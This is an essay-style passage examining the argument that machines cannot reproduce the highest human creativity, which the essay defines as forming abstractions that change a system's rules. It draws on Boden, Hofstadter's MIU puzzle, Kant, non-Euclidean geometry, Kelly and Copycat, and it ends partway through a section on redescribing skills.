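# Is human creativity a power of abstraction that AI cannot reproduce?

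## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine can be creative, and much of the disagreement is about what human creativity is. On one view, people at their most creative abstract far enough from an existing system, such as a style of music or a branch of geometry, to see its rules as rules and change them. A computer cannot do the same, on this view, because it only applies rules. This is the argument from abstraction. Some of its opponents hold that creativity is recombination, which means arranging existing elements in new ways. Others hold that it is search, which means generating many candidates and selecting among them by some standard. Still others deny that rules confine a computer in the way the argument requires.

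### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually define creativity by its products, which must be both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), a survey by the philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes, reports that this is so common in psychology that it is called "the standard definition". Novelty alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who worked for decades on computers and creativity, adds in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that a creative idea must be surprising. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity, each with its own kind of surprise. Combining ideas can produce one that is simply unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. Exploring a familiar style of thinking can produce an idea that fits the style in a way nobody had noticed. Transforming a style can produce an idea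 that seemed impossible until someone had it. The argument from abstraction is about this third kind of creativity.

Not everyone accepts the value condition. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate new torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. It has no value to anyone, even as a torture device, but they think it may still be creative. *Improbable Creativity* (Dorin and Korb, 2009) leaves value out altogether. It defines creativity as the introduction and use of a new generative procedure that has a fairly high chance of producing patterns that earlier procedures were less likely to produce. This dispute matters little to the argument from abstraction, because the cases that interest its defenders, such as new geometries and new kinds of music, are valuable on anybody's account.

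Whether an idea counts as creative depends on what "new" means. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example of the first is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Newton's calculus was likewise creative even if Leibniz had developed it first, because Newton did not copy it. Whatever is new in history is also new to its maker, so historical novelty is the stronger condition. The question of how creative thinking works depends on novelty to the maker. This is hard to check for a language model, because an idea that looks new to the model may have appeared somewhere in the very large amount of human writing it learned from. Historical novelty can therefore be easier to establish,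 even though it is the stronger condition.

### A small formal system and a proof about it

The argument from abstraction also depends on the notion of a formal system: a fixed set of symbols, one or more starting strings, and rules for deriving new strings. The logician Emil Post devised systems of this type in the 1920s. Douglas Hofstadter (1994), in *The MU-puzzle*, a chapter of the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which first appeared in 1979, introduces the idea with a tiny example, the MIU system. Its only symbols are the letters M, I and U. The player starts with the string MI and has four rules:

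1. If a string ends in I, you may add a U at the end.
2. You may double everything after the M: from M*x*, make M*xx*.
3. You may replace III, wherever it occurs, with U.
4. You may delete UU, wherever it occurs.

The rules run in one direction only, and the player may do nothing that they do not allow. The puzzle is to produce MU.

A derivation records, line by line, how the rules lead to a string. Here is one for MUIIU, with a count of the I's for use later.

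| String | How it arises | Number of I's |
|---|---|---|
| MI | starting string | 1 |
| MII | rule 2 | 2 |
| MIIII | rule 2 | 4 |
| MIIIIU | rule 1 | 4 |
| MUIU | rule 3 | 1 |
| MUIUUIU | rule 2 | 2 |
| MUIIU | rule 4 | 2 |

One could search for MU by applying every possible rule to MI, then to each of the resulting strings, and so on. The first round gives two new strings, the second three and the third five, and every string the rules can produce eventually appears. But if MU is not among them, the search never ends, and the growing list never shows that MU is impossible. A person who has tried for a while tends to stop deriving strings and wonder why they can't produce MU.

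The answer depends on the number of I's, *n*. Rules 1 and 4 add or remove only U's, so they don't change *n*. Rule 2 doubles *n*, and rule 3 reduces it by 3. If *n* is not a multiple of 3, neither is 2*n* or *n* − 3. Since *n* starts at 1, it is never a multiple of 3, however long the derivation. MU has no I's, and 0 is a multiple of 3, so the rules cannot produce MU.

That proof is an example of stepping outside a system, which means reasoning about the system's rules instead of only applying them. Hofstadter recommends that the player keep two sheets of paper, one only for strings and the other for English, sketches, arithmetic or anything else that might help. The proof belongs on the second sheet. None of its lines is a move in the game, because it uses terms such as "double", "multiple of 3" and "however long the derivation", and the MIU system has only M, I and U.

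It is also a small example of a higher-level abstraction, a concept that treats many cases, or a whole system of rules, as instances of something more general. The four rules look very different, but when the player considers only what each does to *n*, they reduce to three kinds of arithmetical operation (leave it, double it, subtract 3). The player can then easily see which changes to the rules would matter. Adding a rule that swaps neighbouring I's and U's would not help the player reach MU, since it leaves *n* unchanged, but adding one that deletes II would, since MI could then become MII, then MIIU, then MU.

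### The three premises

With these notions in hand, the argument from abstraction runs as follows.

1. The highest human creativity consists in forming a higher-level abstraction that opens an existing system's rules to change.
2. A machine always works inside a fixed formal system.
3. Nothing that works inside a fixed formal system can form an abstraction that the system does not already contain.

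So AI cannot reproduce the highest human creativity.

Each premise has sympathisers who would not accept the whole argument. Boden's view is close to premise 1. She holds that in the deepest cases of creativity, someone has a thought that was impossible within their conceptual space, her term for the set of things that a field's current rules allow or make intelligible. To have such a thought, the person must first change the rules. Premise 1 is stronger because it requires the change to come about through an abstraction. Boden does not require that, and she thinks a space can be transformed by some computer programs that alter their own rules at random and keep the best results.

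In *What is Creativity?*, the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann defends something like premise 2. He describes an employee who knows no Spanish but composes a Spanish poem by following very detailed rules, some of which call for rolling dice. Readers admire the poem, but Hertzmann expects that most people would not call the employee creative. He thinks a computer is in exactly the same position, because it carries out its instructions without deviation. The idea goes back at least to Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Alan Turing disputed her remark in 1950.

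The AI researcher Alan Bundy makes a claim close to premise 3 in a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). His example is rugby. Players look for new tactics within the rules. The sport's governing board changes the rules, but with safety and spectators' enjoyment in mind, so it is itself exploring a larger space of possible rule changes. When a programmer gets a computer to change the rules of a style, the programmer has nearly always built that larger space beforehand. The hard part of the creative work is then already done, and the computer only explores. Bundy suggests that a space in which exploring could also change the space itself might be a way past this limitation. He therefore treats the limitation as a fact about how people usually write such programs, whereas premise 3 is the stronger claim that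 it always holds.

The word "system" means different things in the two premises. In premise 1, the existing system is something like tonal harmony or the MIU rules, whereas the fixed formal system in premise 2 is the machine's whole program. A machine might therefore be outside the first while remaining inside the second. Hofstadter describes a chess program, the weakest in a Canadian tournament, that could recognise a hopeless position and resign. The program could leave the system if that means "making moves in a chess game", but not if it means whatever its programmers had told it to do. Hofstadter concludes only that a machine *can* go on for ever without noticing the plainest facts about its own activity, whereas a person cannot. He explicitly declines to say that every machine must be like that.

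The other word, "contain", can be read in two ways. If a system contains only the concepts that someone wrote into it at the start, premise 3 is a bold claim, and a single program that built a new concept for itself would refute it. If a system contains everything its rules could ever produce, premise 3 is close to a truism. It then no longer obviously sets a limit worth worrying about, because the system would already contain even a concept that no human had ever thought of, if its rules could produce it. For the argument to work, premise 3 must be true and also rule something out on a single reading of "contain", used throughout.

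### What it would be to reproduce creativity

The word "reproduce" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. Reproducing human creativity might mean matching its products, by coming up with theorems, pictures or theories as new and as good as people's. The psychologist Teresa Amabile assesses creativity by its products, and holds that judges should not need to know where a thing came from. By that standard, machines made a start long ago. Galleries around the world, including the Tate, have shown work by Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON. Dorin and Korb accept this sense in their paper. They say that a machine whose behaviour was convincingly creative would be an outstanding achievement even if it failed some deeper test.

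Or it might mean matching the process, so that the machine reaches its result as people do, or at least in a way that shares the important features. Hertzmann is concerned with this meaning. He points out that a helicopter and a hummingbird both hover, but a helicopter is a poor model of how a hummingbird works. In his view, present systems imitate the outward phenomena of creative work through almost entirely different mechanisms.

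Finally it might mean having the intention behind the work, so that the machine means to make what it makes.

The argument from abstraction is about the creative process, and its conclusion is that a machine cannot form a new abstraction. To conclude that machines cannot match what humans produce, one must also assume that there is no other way to produce it, which is open to doubt. Dorin and Korb allow that a dull brute-force search might find a new way of generating things, and they would still count its introduction and use as creative. Someone could accept all three premises, agree with Dorin and Korb about search, and expect machines to equal the best human work without forming new abstractions.

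### Whether creativity requires intention

Many philosophers think that matching product and process would still not be enough. In Berys Gaut's example, the best known, you walk through a studio and knock over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. The painting is new, valuable and surprising, but you have not been creative, because it was luck. Paul and Stokes argue more generally in *Attributing Creativity* that nothing counts as creative unless the right sort of process produced it, and they take agency to be central to that process. They think it is nonsense to call a sunset creative. They also point out that "creative" is a term of praise, and that it makes no sense to praise those who are not responsible for what they do. They apply this view to AI art in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, where they hold that real creativity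 is an expression of agency and that novelty and value are not enough.

Theorists disagree about whether creativity requires agency. The psychologists' definitions cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do not mention it, and at least two theorists, Rudolf Arnheim and (in later work) Boden, have called trees or evolutionary processes creative.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, propose dropping the requirement. They note that its defenders rely mostly on intuitions about how people use the word "creative", and they argue that this usage has changed. They tracked the phrase "creative AI" alongside "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of books and a 23.5-billion-word corpus of online news, up to 2022. In the books, "creative AI" rises steeply from about 2017, and there is a recent rise in the news corpus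 too.

This is rather weak evidence, and Pearson and colleagues call it only suggestive. They acknowledge that a writer may use the phrase to deny that there is any such thing. It is also a common label for software that people use in creative work, and whoever uses the label need not be crediting the software with anything. Better support comes from philosophers such as Peter Langland-Hassan and Tom McClelland, who call generative AI creative while granting that it has no intentions, so they cannot have confused creativity with having intentions. On the other side, Caterina Moruzzi found in a survey that people rate artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and that the two ratings tend to go together. That fits quite well with the idea that agency is part of what people mean by creativity, but it doesn't show that they require it.

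Pearson and colleagues replace intention with creative *ability*. On their account, when we call something creative, we infer that its internal organisation could produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. The spilled paint doesn't qualify, because nothing about the accident suggests that you could do it again. Intention is one kind of evidence for this ability, as are repeated success, being able to explain the work afterwards, and being able to adapt when something gets in the way. None of these is indispensable. Emily Brontë finished only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* took planning and many smaller feats of invention, which is reason enough to think that she could have written another.

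The proposal handles the spilled paint well and explains why intentions seem to matter so much in the human case. It still treats the organisation behind a product as relevant to creativity, so it does not affect the argument from abstraction. If the premises of that argument are true, no machine has an organisation that could form the abstractions in question, and if one of them is false, the argument fails. Neither result depends on whether creativity requires intention. The dispute over premises 1 to 3 is therefore mainly about product and process, and it can continue without deciding whether machines mean anything by what they make.

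### In principle and at present

The argument from abstraction is about what AI cannot do in principle. If it is sound, no program will ever do what the best human creators do, however large it is and however much it has learned. People often confuse this with the separate claim that present systems do not do so. Hertzmann's essay makes both kinds of claim. He writes that current algorithms hardly attempt to model what psychologists regard as crucial to human creativity, which could change. He also writes that all our algorithms will still just be sets of instructions, which is meant to be true permanently.

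Boden distinguishes what computers could do in principle from what they are likely to do in practice. To make a really subtle joke, she says, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as ours and ways of making and judging connections as fine as ours. "In principle, this isn't impossible", since the human brain does not do it by magic, but she advises readers not to expect it soon. Such forecasts can become outdated quickly. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, the best example she could offer of a machine combining ideas was JAPE, a program that produced nine types of children's pun by filling in templates with the help of a network of some 30,000 items.

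The two claims also need different evidence. A model's failure on a test of abstraction today supports the claim about present systems but adds very little support to the claim in principle, because the next model may pass. One clear success would count against the claim in principle as it applies to creative products, but for the creative process we would also need to know something about how the machine reached its result. A flaw in the argument would not show that any existing machine is creative in the highest sense. Even if all three premises were false, present systems might still fall short for lack of training, memory or a good way of judging their own ideas.

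## Creativity as changing the rules

Premise 1 contains two claims. The first is that the highest human creativity changes the rules of an existing system, and the second is that it does so through an abstraction. Many people accept the first claim without having a view on the second. The philosopher Jonas Bozenhard notes in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* that philosophers and scientists tend to think of creativity in terms of rules, and to treat rule-breaking as the mark of its most spectacular cases. The idea is older than the word "creativity", which Bozenhard traces to 1875.

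### Kant on genius

The best-known early statement of this idea comes from Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), which defines genius as "the talent (natural endowment) which gives the rule to art". *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the puzzle this definition answers. Every art needs rules, but no rule can determine whether something is beautiful, so an artist cannot make a beautiful work by following one. Kant concludes that the rule must come from the artist's own nature. It appears only in the finished work, which other artists take as a model. Kant adds that a school eventually forms to teach whatever rules its members can extract from the master's example.

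Kant says the products of genius must be exemplary as well as original, meaning that others can use them as a standard, because there can be "original nonsense". He mocks "shallow minds" who throw off all academic rules to prove their genius, comparing them to riders who think they look better on an ill-tempered horse than on a trained one. In his view, genius supplies only the material, and giving that material form requires trained talent. *A New Look at Kant's Genius* argues that this view is incompatible with his definition of genius, in which nature gives the artist the rule itself.

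Two parts of Kant's account fit premise 1 badly. First, he restricts genius to fine art, while the argument from abstraction needs to cover geometry as well as poetry. He denies genius to Newton because Newton could explain every step of his discoveries to other people, whereas Homer could not explain how his ideas came together. Second, and more seriously, Kant's genius does not know how the work came about, while the argument from abstraction describes someone who sees the rules of a system as rules and could presumably say which ones had changed. Kant therefore supports the claim that great artists make new rules, but not the claim that they do so by seeing the old ones as rules.

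### Transforming a space and jumping out of a system

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) explains that her three kinds of creativity differ both in how they surprise us and in what happens to the rules. Combining relies on associations between ideas rather than on the rules of a style, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploring leaves the rules of a conceptual space fixed, while transforming alters or drops at least one of them. Her favourite example of transforming is August Kekulé's work on benzene. Chemists had assumed that the carbon atoms in organic molecules form open strings, which meant that benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé proposed that the string could close into a ring, which opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

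In a 1994 lecture, Boden lists some of the things a person can do to a rule, among them weakening it, negating it and substituting a different number or chemical element. The new space has to stay closely related to the old one, she says, or nobody would understand the new ideas. She also admits that exploring shades into transforming, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something new. Palladio put no window bays in his villas. An architect who adds semicircular bays to a Palladian design has broken a rule, but the style remains obvious, and Boden calls this "tweaking" and counts it as exploration. (The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins treats even transformation as exploration at a higher level.)

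Hofstadter calls leaving a rut "jootsing", from "jumping out of the system". *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, by Rickles, quotes the passages in *Metamagical Themas* that introduce the idea. Hofstadter writes there that art progresses as people recognise ruts and break out of them into ever wider worlds, and that this ability "seems the antithesis of the mechanical". Rickles thinks it gives people an edge over AI, at least so far. But in the same passage Hofstadter says that nobody can formalise the totality of this endless jootsing in a computer "or in any finite brain or set of brains", so the limit applies to people as much as to machines. He also denies that mechanised creativity would end art. He calls its arrival "a day to look forward to" because it would open the eyes of people and computers alike to new kinds of beauty.

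The blog The Muser also quotes him as saying that creativity is the essence of what is not mechanical, "Yet every creative act is mechanical." The first half probably describes behaviour and the second what produces it, which would resolve the apparent contradiction. A person whose neurons always follow physical laws need not be stuck in repetitive behaviour.

Hofstadter's feelings about the prospect have gone back and forth. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he called it "grotesque" to think that a cheap music box might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written (quoted in arj.no's *Douglas Hofstadter is discussing music and artificial intelligence*, 2006). According to Boden, he changed his mind about what traditional AI could do when he played through new "Chopin mazurkas" by David Cope's program Emmy. In Horgan's interview *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God,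 Utopia and Gaza* (2025), he was frightened by today's AI as a whole and thought humanity might end up like cockroaches beside its successors. So although Hofstadter came up with the idea of jootsing, his views give little support to the claim that no machine will ever do it.

### What rests on a rule

Some rules matter more than others. Boden illustrates this with a grammar of three-dimensional shapes that researchers have used to describe Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses. A designer who follows the grammar decides on balconies very late, so adding one doesn't change the rest of the house. The designer decides on the fireplace early, and much of the building depends on that decision.

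In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) define this idea mathematically. They represent a scientific field as a graph, here a finite set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a constraint on what the field allows, and arrows run from each constraint to those it directly depends on. No path of arrows returns to its starting point. A constraint that depends on no others is an axiom, and the rest are rules. The *transformative potential* of a constraint is the number of other constraints that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

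Here is a small graph for plane geometry. P is the parallel postulate: through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line parallel to it. For simplicity, N stands for all of Euclid's other axioms.

| Constraint | Rests directly on | What depends on it | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: the other axioms | nothing | O, A, T, Q | 4 |
| P: the parallel postulate | nothing | A, T, Q | 3 |
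| O: where two lines cross, opposite angles are equal | N | nothing | 0 |
| A: a line crossing two parallels makes equal alternate angles | N, P | T, Q | 2 |
| T: the angles of a triangle add up to 180° | N, A | Q | 1 |
| Q: the angles of a four-sided figure add up to 360° | T | nothing | 0 |

If someone changes P, then A, T and Q all lose their support, while O is safe. A change to T would directly threaten only Q. Schapiro and colleagues prove that the constraint with the greatest potential is always an axiom. Take any rule R, and let *u* be something it rests on. Whatever depends on R also depends on *u*, and so does R itself, so *u* has at least one more dependent than R. If *u* is a rule too, repeat the step. The graph is finite and has no loops, so the process must end at an axiom. (It doesn't follow that every axiom outranks every rule. An axiom that supported only one rule would have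 a potential of 1, which is less than A has.)

I̶t is worth being careful about what the number measures.

The number depends on which statements people choose as axioms. Given Euclid's other axioms in their full modern form, one can assume T and prove P from it, and then T has the higher potential although the geometry is the same. The number also measures only how much might have to change, so a ruinous change to an axiom scores as high as a brilliant one. Schapiro and colleagues don't try to reconstruct how any scientist arrived at a change. They hope their theory will help to build "AI super-scientists", in which a language model would propose changes to a field's graph, so they evidently don't think only humans can come up with such changes.

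### Four changes of rule

There are at least three ways to change a rule. Removing it allows new cases while keeping the old ones possible. Negating it replaces it with a contrary rule, which excludes the old cases. Generalising it replaces it with a broader rule that has the old one as a special case.

| Example | Rule that changed | What stayed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Euclidean geometry | There is exactly one parallel through a point | In the hyperbolic case, all the other axioms | Negation, then generalisation |
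| Atonal music | A piece has a home key | The twelve notes, the instruments, the concert | Removal |
| Cubism | A picture shows its subject from one viewpoint | Paint, canvas, familiar subjects | Removal, or arguably generalisation |
| Duchamp's *Fountain* | The artist makes the artwork | Title, signature, exhibition | Generalisation, on its defenders' account |

Schapiro and colleagues describe the geometrical case both as altering the parallel postulate and as removing it, but these have different results. Without the postulate, one can still prove that the angles of a triangle never add up to more than 180°, but not whether they add up to exactly that. If the postulate is changed so that a line has at least two parallels through any point outside it, the sum is always less than 180°. This is the hyperbolic geometry that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published around 1830. Having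 no parallels at all gives elliptic geometry, but that requires changes to other axioms as well. In 1854, Bernhard Riemann generalised these geometries by describing spaces whose curvature can vary from place to place. Euclid's plane is the special case in which the curvature is zero everywhere.

For centuries, composers had made increasingly daring departures from the home key before returning to it. In Boden's account, Schoenberg dropped the home key. In the 1920s he went further and adopted a method that puts all twelve notes in a fixed order so that none predominates. This was closer to a negation, because it ruled out the predominant note that tonal music had required. In *Creating with Constraints*, Hasegawa (2022) cites Schoenberg as an artist who invents a constraint and then chooses to work within it.

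The cubists, beginning with Picasso and Braque, gave up the single viewpoint, so that one face could appear from the front and the side at once. In *The Types of Creativity*, du Sautoy mentions the position of the eyes on either side of the nose as an assumption that a transformation can drop. We could equally say that the cubists generalised the old rule, since a picture from one viewpoint is a special case of a picture from several. The paintings fit both descriptions, and we can't always tell from a work whether the artist dropped a rule or found a broader one. This is awkward for premise 1, because finding a broader rule sounds much more like abstraction than dropping a rule does.

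With the readymade, the change in the rules is not visible in the object. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp bought a urinal, signed it "R. Mutt", called it *Fountain* and sent it to a New York exhibition that had promised to accept everything. The organisers refused to show it. Its defenders replied that it did not matter whether the artist had made it by hand, because he had chosen it. If they were right, an artist can produce an artwork by choosing an object as well as by making one. But *Fountain* also depended on its title, signature and exhibition, without which it would have been an ordinary urinal.

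All four examples support the claim that admired work sometimes changes rules, but they give less support to the claim that an abstraction has to come first. Bolyai and Lobachevsky changed the rule about parallels more than twenty years before Riemann supplied the general concept. A defender of premise 1 could reply that seeing the postulate as optional already required an abstraction. That may be right, but it would be a much more modest abstraction.

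### Broken rules that lead nowhere

Du Sautoy suggests that transformation can come from dropping constraints and seeing what emerges. He adds that the creative act lies in choosing what to drop so that something of value results. Arithmetic shows why the choice matters. One old rule is that no number has a negative square. Mathematicians dropped it by introducing a number *i* with *i*² = −1, kept the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication, and obtained the complex numbers. Another old rule is that nobody may divide by zero. Dropping that one would introduce a number *w* with 0 × *w* = 1. But the ordinary laws make 0 × *w* equal to 0, so 1 would equal 0 and every number would be the same, leaving nothing to explore.

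Dropping a rule can make a space smaller. The four rules of the MIU system are permissions, so a player who gives one up cannot derive any new strings and still cannot reach MU. Adding a rule that let the player replace any string with any other would produce MU immediately, but it would also produce every other string and make the puzzle trivial.

Boden compares two art programs that make random changes of different sizes. Karl Sims's program displayed twelve images at a time, and a person chose one or two to breed from. Its mutations could join two pieces of image-drawing code or nest one inside the other, so the offspring often looked nothing like their parents. Boden calls it "almost too transformational". It could not sustain a style, and people who tried to steer it towards particular colours or shapes soon got features they did not want. William Latham, a professional sculptor, preferred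 to allow his program only small changes, such as a new value for a number. He got images that he says he could not have imagined, and they still looked like his work.

Changing the rules is therefore not enough for creativity. Something has to distinguish the changes worth keeping from the rest, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also says. In geometry, consistency helps to do this. It is much less clear what could do it in art, and one answer is that the community decides.

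### Kelly's argument from what a community values

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), the philosopher Sean Kelly bases an argument against machine creativity on that answer. He grants that we could easily make a machine that changes its own rules of composition and produces music as different from ours as Schoenberg's was from the music of his day, but he denies that this would make the machine another Schoenberg. His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

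1. The most radical creativity changes what a community counts as good.
2. Listeners credited Schoenberg with such a change because they could hear in his music a vision of what the world should be.
3. An algorithm is not a moral agent, so anyone who knows that a piece came from an algorithm cannot properly take it to express such a vision.
4. So we cannot properly credit a machine with the most radical creativity.

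Kelly thinks AlphaGo, the program that taught experts new ways to play Go, is creative in an important sense. But a strategy in Go is good if and only if it wins, and no player can change that. He treats mathematics as closer to music. He says we might even consider an AI a creative mathematician if it settled a famous open problem with a clever proof that experts could follow. But it would not have reshaped the subject as Emmy Noether or Alexander Grothendieck did. He also argues that a proof no expert could understand would not count as a proof. He concludes that a machine could not massively surpass us in mathematics.

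The most important objection is that whether a community takes up an idea is not a property of the maker's thinking. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime. The later acceptance of their ideas did not change how they had come to have them. If two composers invented the same method by the same train of thought, but a fire destroyed one composer's scores before anyone heard them, only the other would be creative by Kelly's standard. This may be a reasonable way to award honours, but it doesn't describe what either mind did, which is the subject of the argument from abstraction.

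Kelly has a partial answer. He requires only that we be able to interpret the work as a response to what the age needed, not that the artist consciously intended it as one. But listeners who did not know where a piece came from could interpret it that way whether a person or an algorithm had composed it. On Kelly's account, learning that an algorithm composed it would stop them. The argument then depends entirely on step 3, which is not specifically about changing rules. Someone who thinks that human brains also carry out computations will reject step 3, and Kelly mostly sets this view aside rather than refuting it.

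Kelly sometimes states his conclusion more strongly, claiming that a machine cannot bring about changes in our standards. If "bring about" means "cause", this is doubtful. Photography helped to change what painters and their public wanted from a painting, even though a camera has no vision of the human good. The claim that we should not credit a machine with such changes is more defensible, but Kelly himself says that this depends on the norms we allow to govern our culture, so it is not a limit on what a machine can produce.

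His dilemma about mathematics also overlooks that following a proof is usually far easier than finding it. A machine could far surpass experts and remain intelligible to them if it found a great many proofs that they could follow but would never have found themselves.

### Great work that keeps the rules

A lot of admired work changes no important rules. In her 1994 lecture, Boden said that Mozart was "not a great transformer" and that his greatness lay in how much he found in existing musical spaces. In 2009 she acknowledged that he had some moments of transformation, but said they were relatively rare. Shakespeare's poetic images are combinations. Boden estimated that the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, even when no one has done it before.

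*Creativity identified with transformation*, from lecture materials at the University of Sussex, quotes Boden's earlier, stricter view that an idea produced by the same rules as familiar ideas can be merely novel, but not genuinely creative. By that test, most of Mozart's work would be merely novel. Her later view, that there are three kinds of creativity and all deserve respect, is much easier to believe.

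This is a problem for the phrase "consists in" in premise 1. If it means that every example of the highest creativity changes the rules, Mozart is a counterexample. A defender could reply that Mozart made small changes to the rules in piece after piece. But if small changes count, so do the Sunday painter's small departures from what a teacher taught, and so does the output of Latham's program. The defender could instead require fundamental changes and say that Mozart's creativity was not of the highest kind. That is consistent, but "highest" would then mean only "transformational", and calling work the highest would no longer imply that it is the best.

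The most defensible version of premise 1 therefore covers only creativity that changes the rules in a fundamental and fruitful way. The conclusion of the argument from abstraction is then limited to the same kind of creativity. Even if the rest of the argument is sound, it gives no reason to think that a machine could not do what Mozart did for most of his life.

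## What a higher-level abstraction is

According to the other half of premise 1, people change a system's rules by forming a higher-level abstraction. "Abstraction" can mean at least four things here: dropping a condition, finding something that stays the same through a set of changes, mapping one structure onto another, or putting an existing skill into a form one can inspect. These take different abilities, and a machine might be good at one and bad at another, so anyone who claims that machines cannot abstract needs to say which they mean.

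### Dropping a condition

A concept with fewer conditions covers more cases. A square is a four-sided figure with four right angles and four equal sides, and if we drop the requirement of equal sides, we get the rectangle. Geometers did the same on a larger scale when they dropped the parallel postulate from Euclid's axioms. Whatever follows from the remaining axioms is true in both Euclid's plane and the hyperbolic plane. In both, for example, a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. But the more general geometry has fewer theorems. It loses Pythagoras's theorem, for instance, because the proof needs the parallel postulate.

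A program could easily go through a list of axioms and delete each in turn. It is harder to tell which of the resulting systems deserves study, and harder still to compile the list in the first place. Euclid had written down the parallel postulate, so his successors could consider doing without it. But he did not write down everything he relied on. His first proof draws two circles and assumes that they cross, although none of his postulates guarantees this. Mathematicians had to notice that assumption before they could deliberately drop it.

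### Finding an invariant

An invariant is a feature that stays the same under every change of a certain kind. In the MIU system, the rules can raise or lower the number of I's, but none can turn a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is.

In another well-known puzzle, you cut two diagonally opposite corner squares off a plain 8 × 8 board and have to work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying out arrangements doesn't settle the question, but the answer is obvious once you colour the squares like a chessboard. Every domino then covers one black square and one white one. The missing corners had the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it.

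The board in the puzzle was plain, and the solver added the colours. Finding an invariant can therefore require a concept that appears nowhere in the statement of the problem, whereas dropping a condition only removes something. The solver can also use the invariant to tell which changes to the rules would help. A new piece that covered two squares of the same colour might make the puzzle solvable, but adding more dominoes would not.

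### Mapping one structure onto another

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner describes what people carry over when they understand an analogy such as "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system". She distinguishes attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (a planet revolves around the sun). Higher-order relations hold between other relations (the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve). On her account, people match the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet, discard the attributes, and try to keep the relations. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls the systematicity principle.

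It explains why some relations carry over and others don't. The sun is more massive than a planet, and hotter. These facts have the same form, but only the first carries over to the atom. Mass is tied to attraction and motion, since the sun would revolve around the planet if the planet were more massive. Temperature has no such ties to the rest of the system.

An analogy becomes an abstraction when we leave out the particular objects. If we replace "sun" and "planet" with "central object" and "peripheral object", we get the concept of a central force system, which covers both the solar system and, in this simple picture, the atom. Gentner (2025) reports in the survey *Analogy* that comparing two cases makes their common structure easier to remember and reuse, especially if the structure is named. People are much worse at thinking of the right case to compare. In one experiment, participants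 had to find a persuasive analogy for a scenario that had the same structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen. About 70% used the film when it also resembled the scenario on the surface, but only 30% did when it didn't, which suggests that the human power of abstraction may be less general than people claim.

Hofstadter and his student Melanie Mitchell built a program, Copycat, to model how people make analogies. It works on strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Almost everyone answers *ijl*. It is harder to say what *ijkk* should change to if *aabc* changes to *aabd*. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 2012), a chapter of a book that first appeared in 1995, discusses several answers.

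| Answer | Rule behind it | Concepts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| *ijkl* | Replace the rightmost letter with the next letter of the alphabet | None |
| *ijll* | Replace the rightmost group with the next letter | Letter became group |
| *jjkk* | Replace the leftmost letter with the next letter | Rightmost became leftmost |
| *hjkk* | Replace the leftmost letter with the previous letter | Rightmost became leftmost, and next became previous |

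Most people find *ijkl* crude because it ignores the doubled *k*. Those who consciously try to account for both doubled letters most often answer *hjkk*. They match *aa* with *kk*, which reverses the string, so they also reverse the direction of the alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell call such a change of concept a "slippage". A slippage requires some pressure from the problem. Nothing in *ijk* suggests reading it backwards, so *hjk* would be a bizarre answer to the easier problem.

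Copycat has a network of roughly 60 concepts, such as "successor", "group" and "opposite", with a distance between related ones. Each concept has a fixed "depth", which represents how abstract it is. The program runs many tiny pieces of code, chosen at random but with a bias towards the more promising ones, which look for relationships among the letters and build or destroy groupings. Their findings activate concepts in the network. Active concepts trigger more code to look for further instances of them, and the distances between concepts change, so that some slippages become more likely. An earlier memo by Hofstadter, also called *The Copycat Project* (1984), explains the bias towards abstract concepts. He thought the depth and power of an analogy were proportional to its abstractness, though he warned that too much abstraction could spoil it.

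Copycat therefore changes a rule to suit a new case, and does so for reasons that people recognise. But its programmers chose the concepts and decided how deep each one was. Copycat shows that a computer can carry out this type of abstraction in a tiny domain with supplied concepts. It doesn't show whether a machine can acquire new ones.

### Redescribing a skill

People can often do something well without being able to explain how. In *Précis of Beyond modularity*, the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1994) proposed that much of human development consists of overcoming this limitation. In a process she called "representational redescription", information that the mind holds only as part of a skill gradually becomes explicit knowledge that it can use for other purposes.

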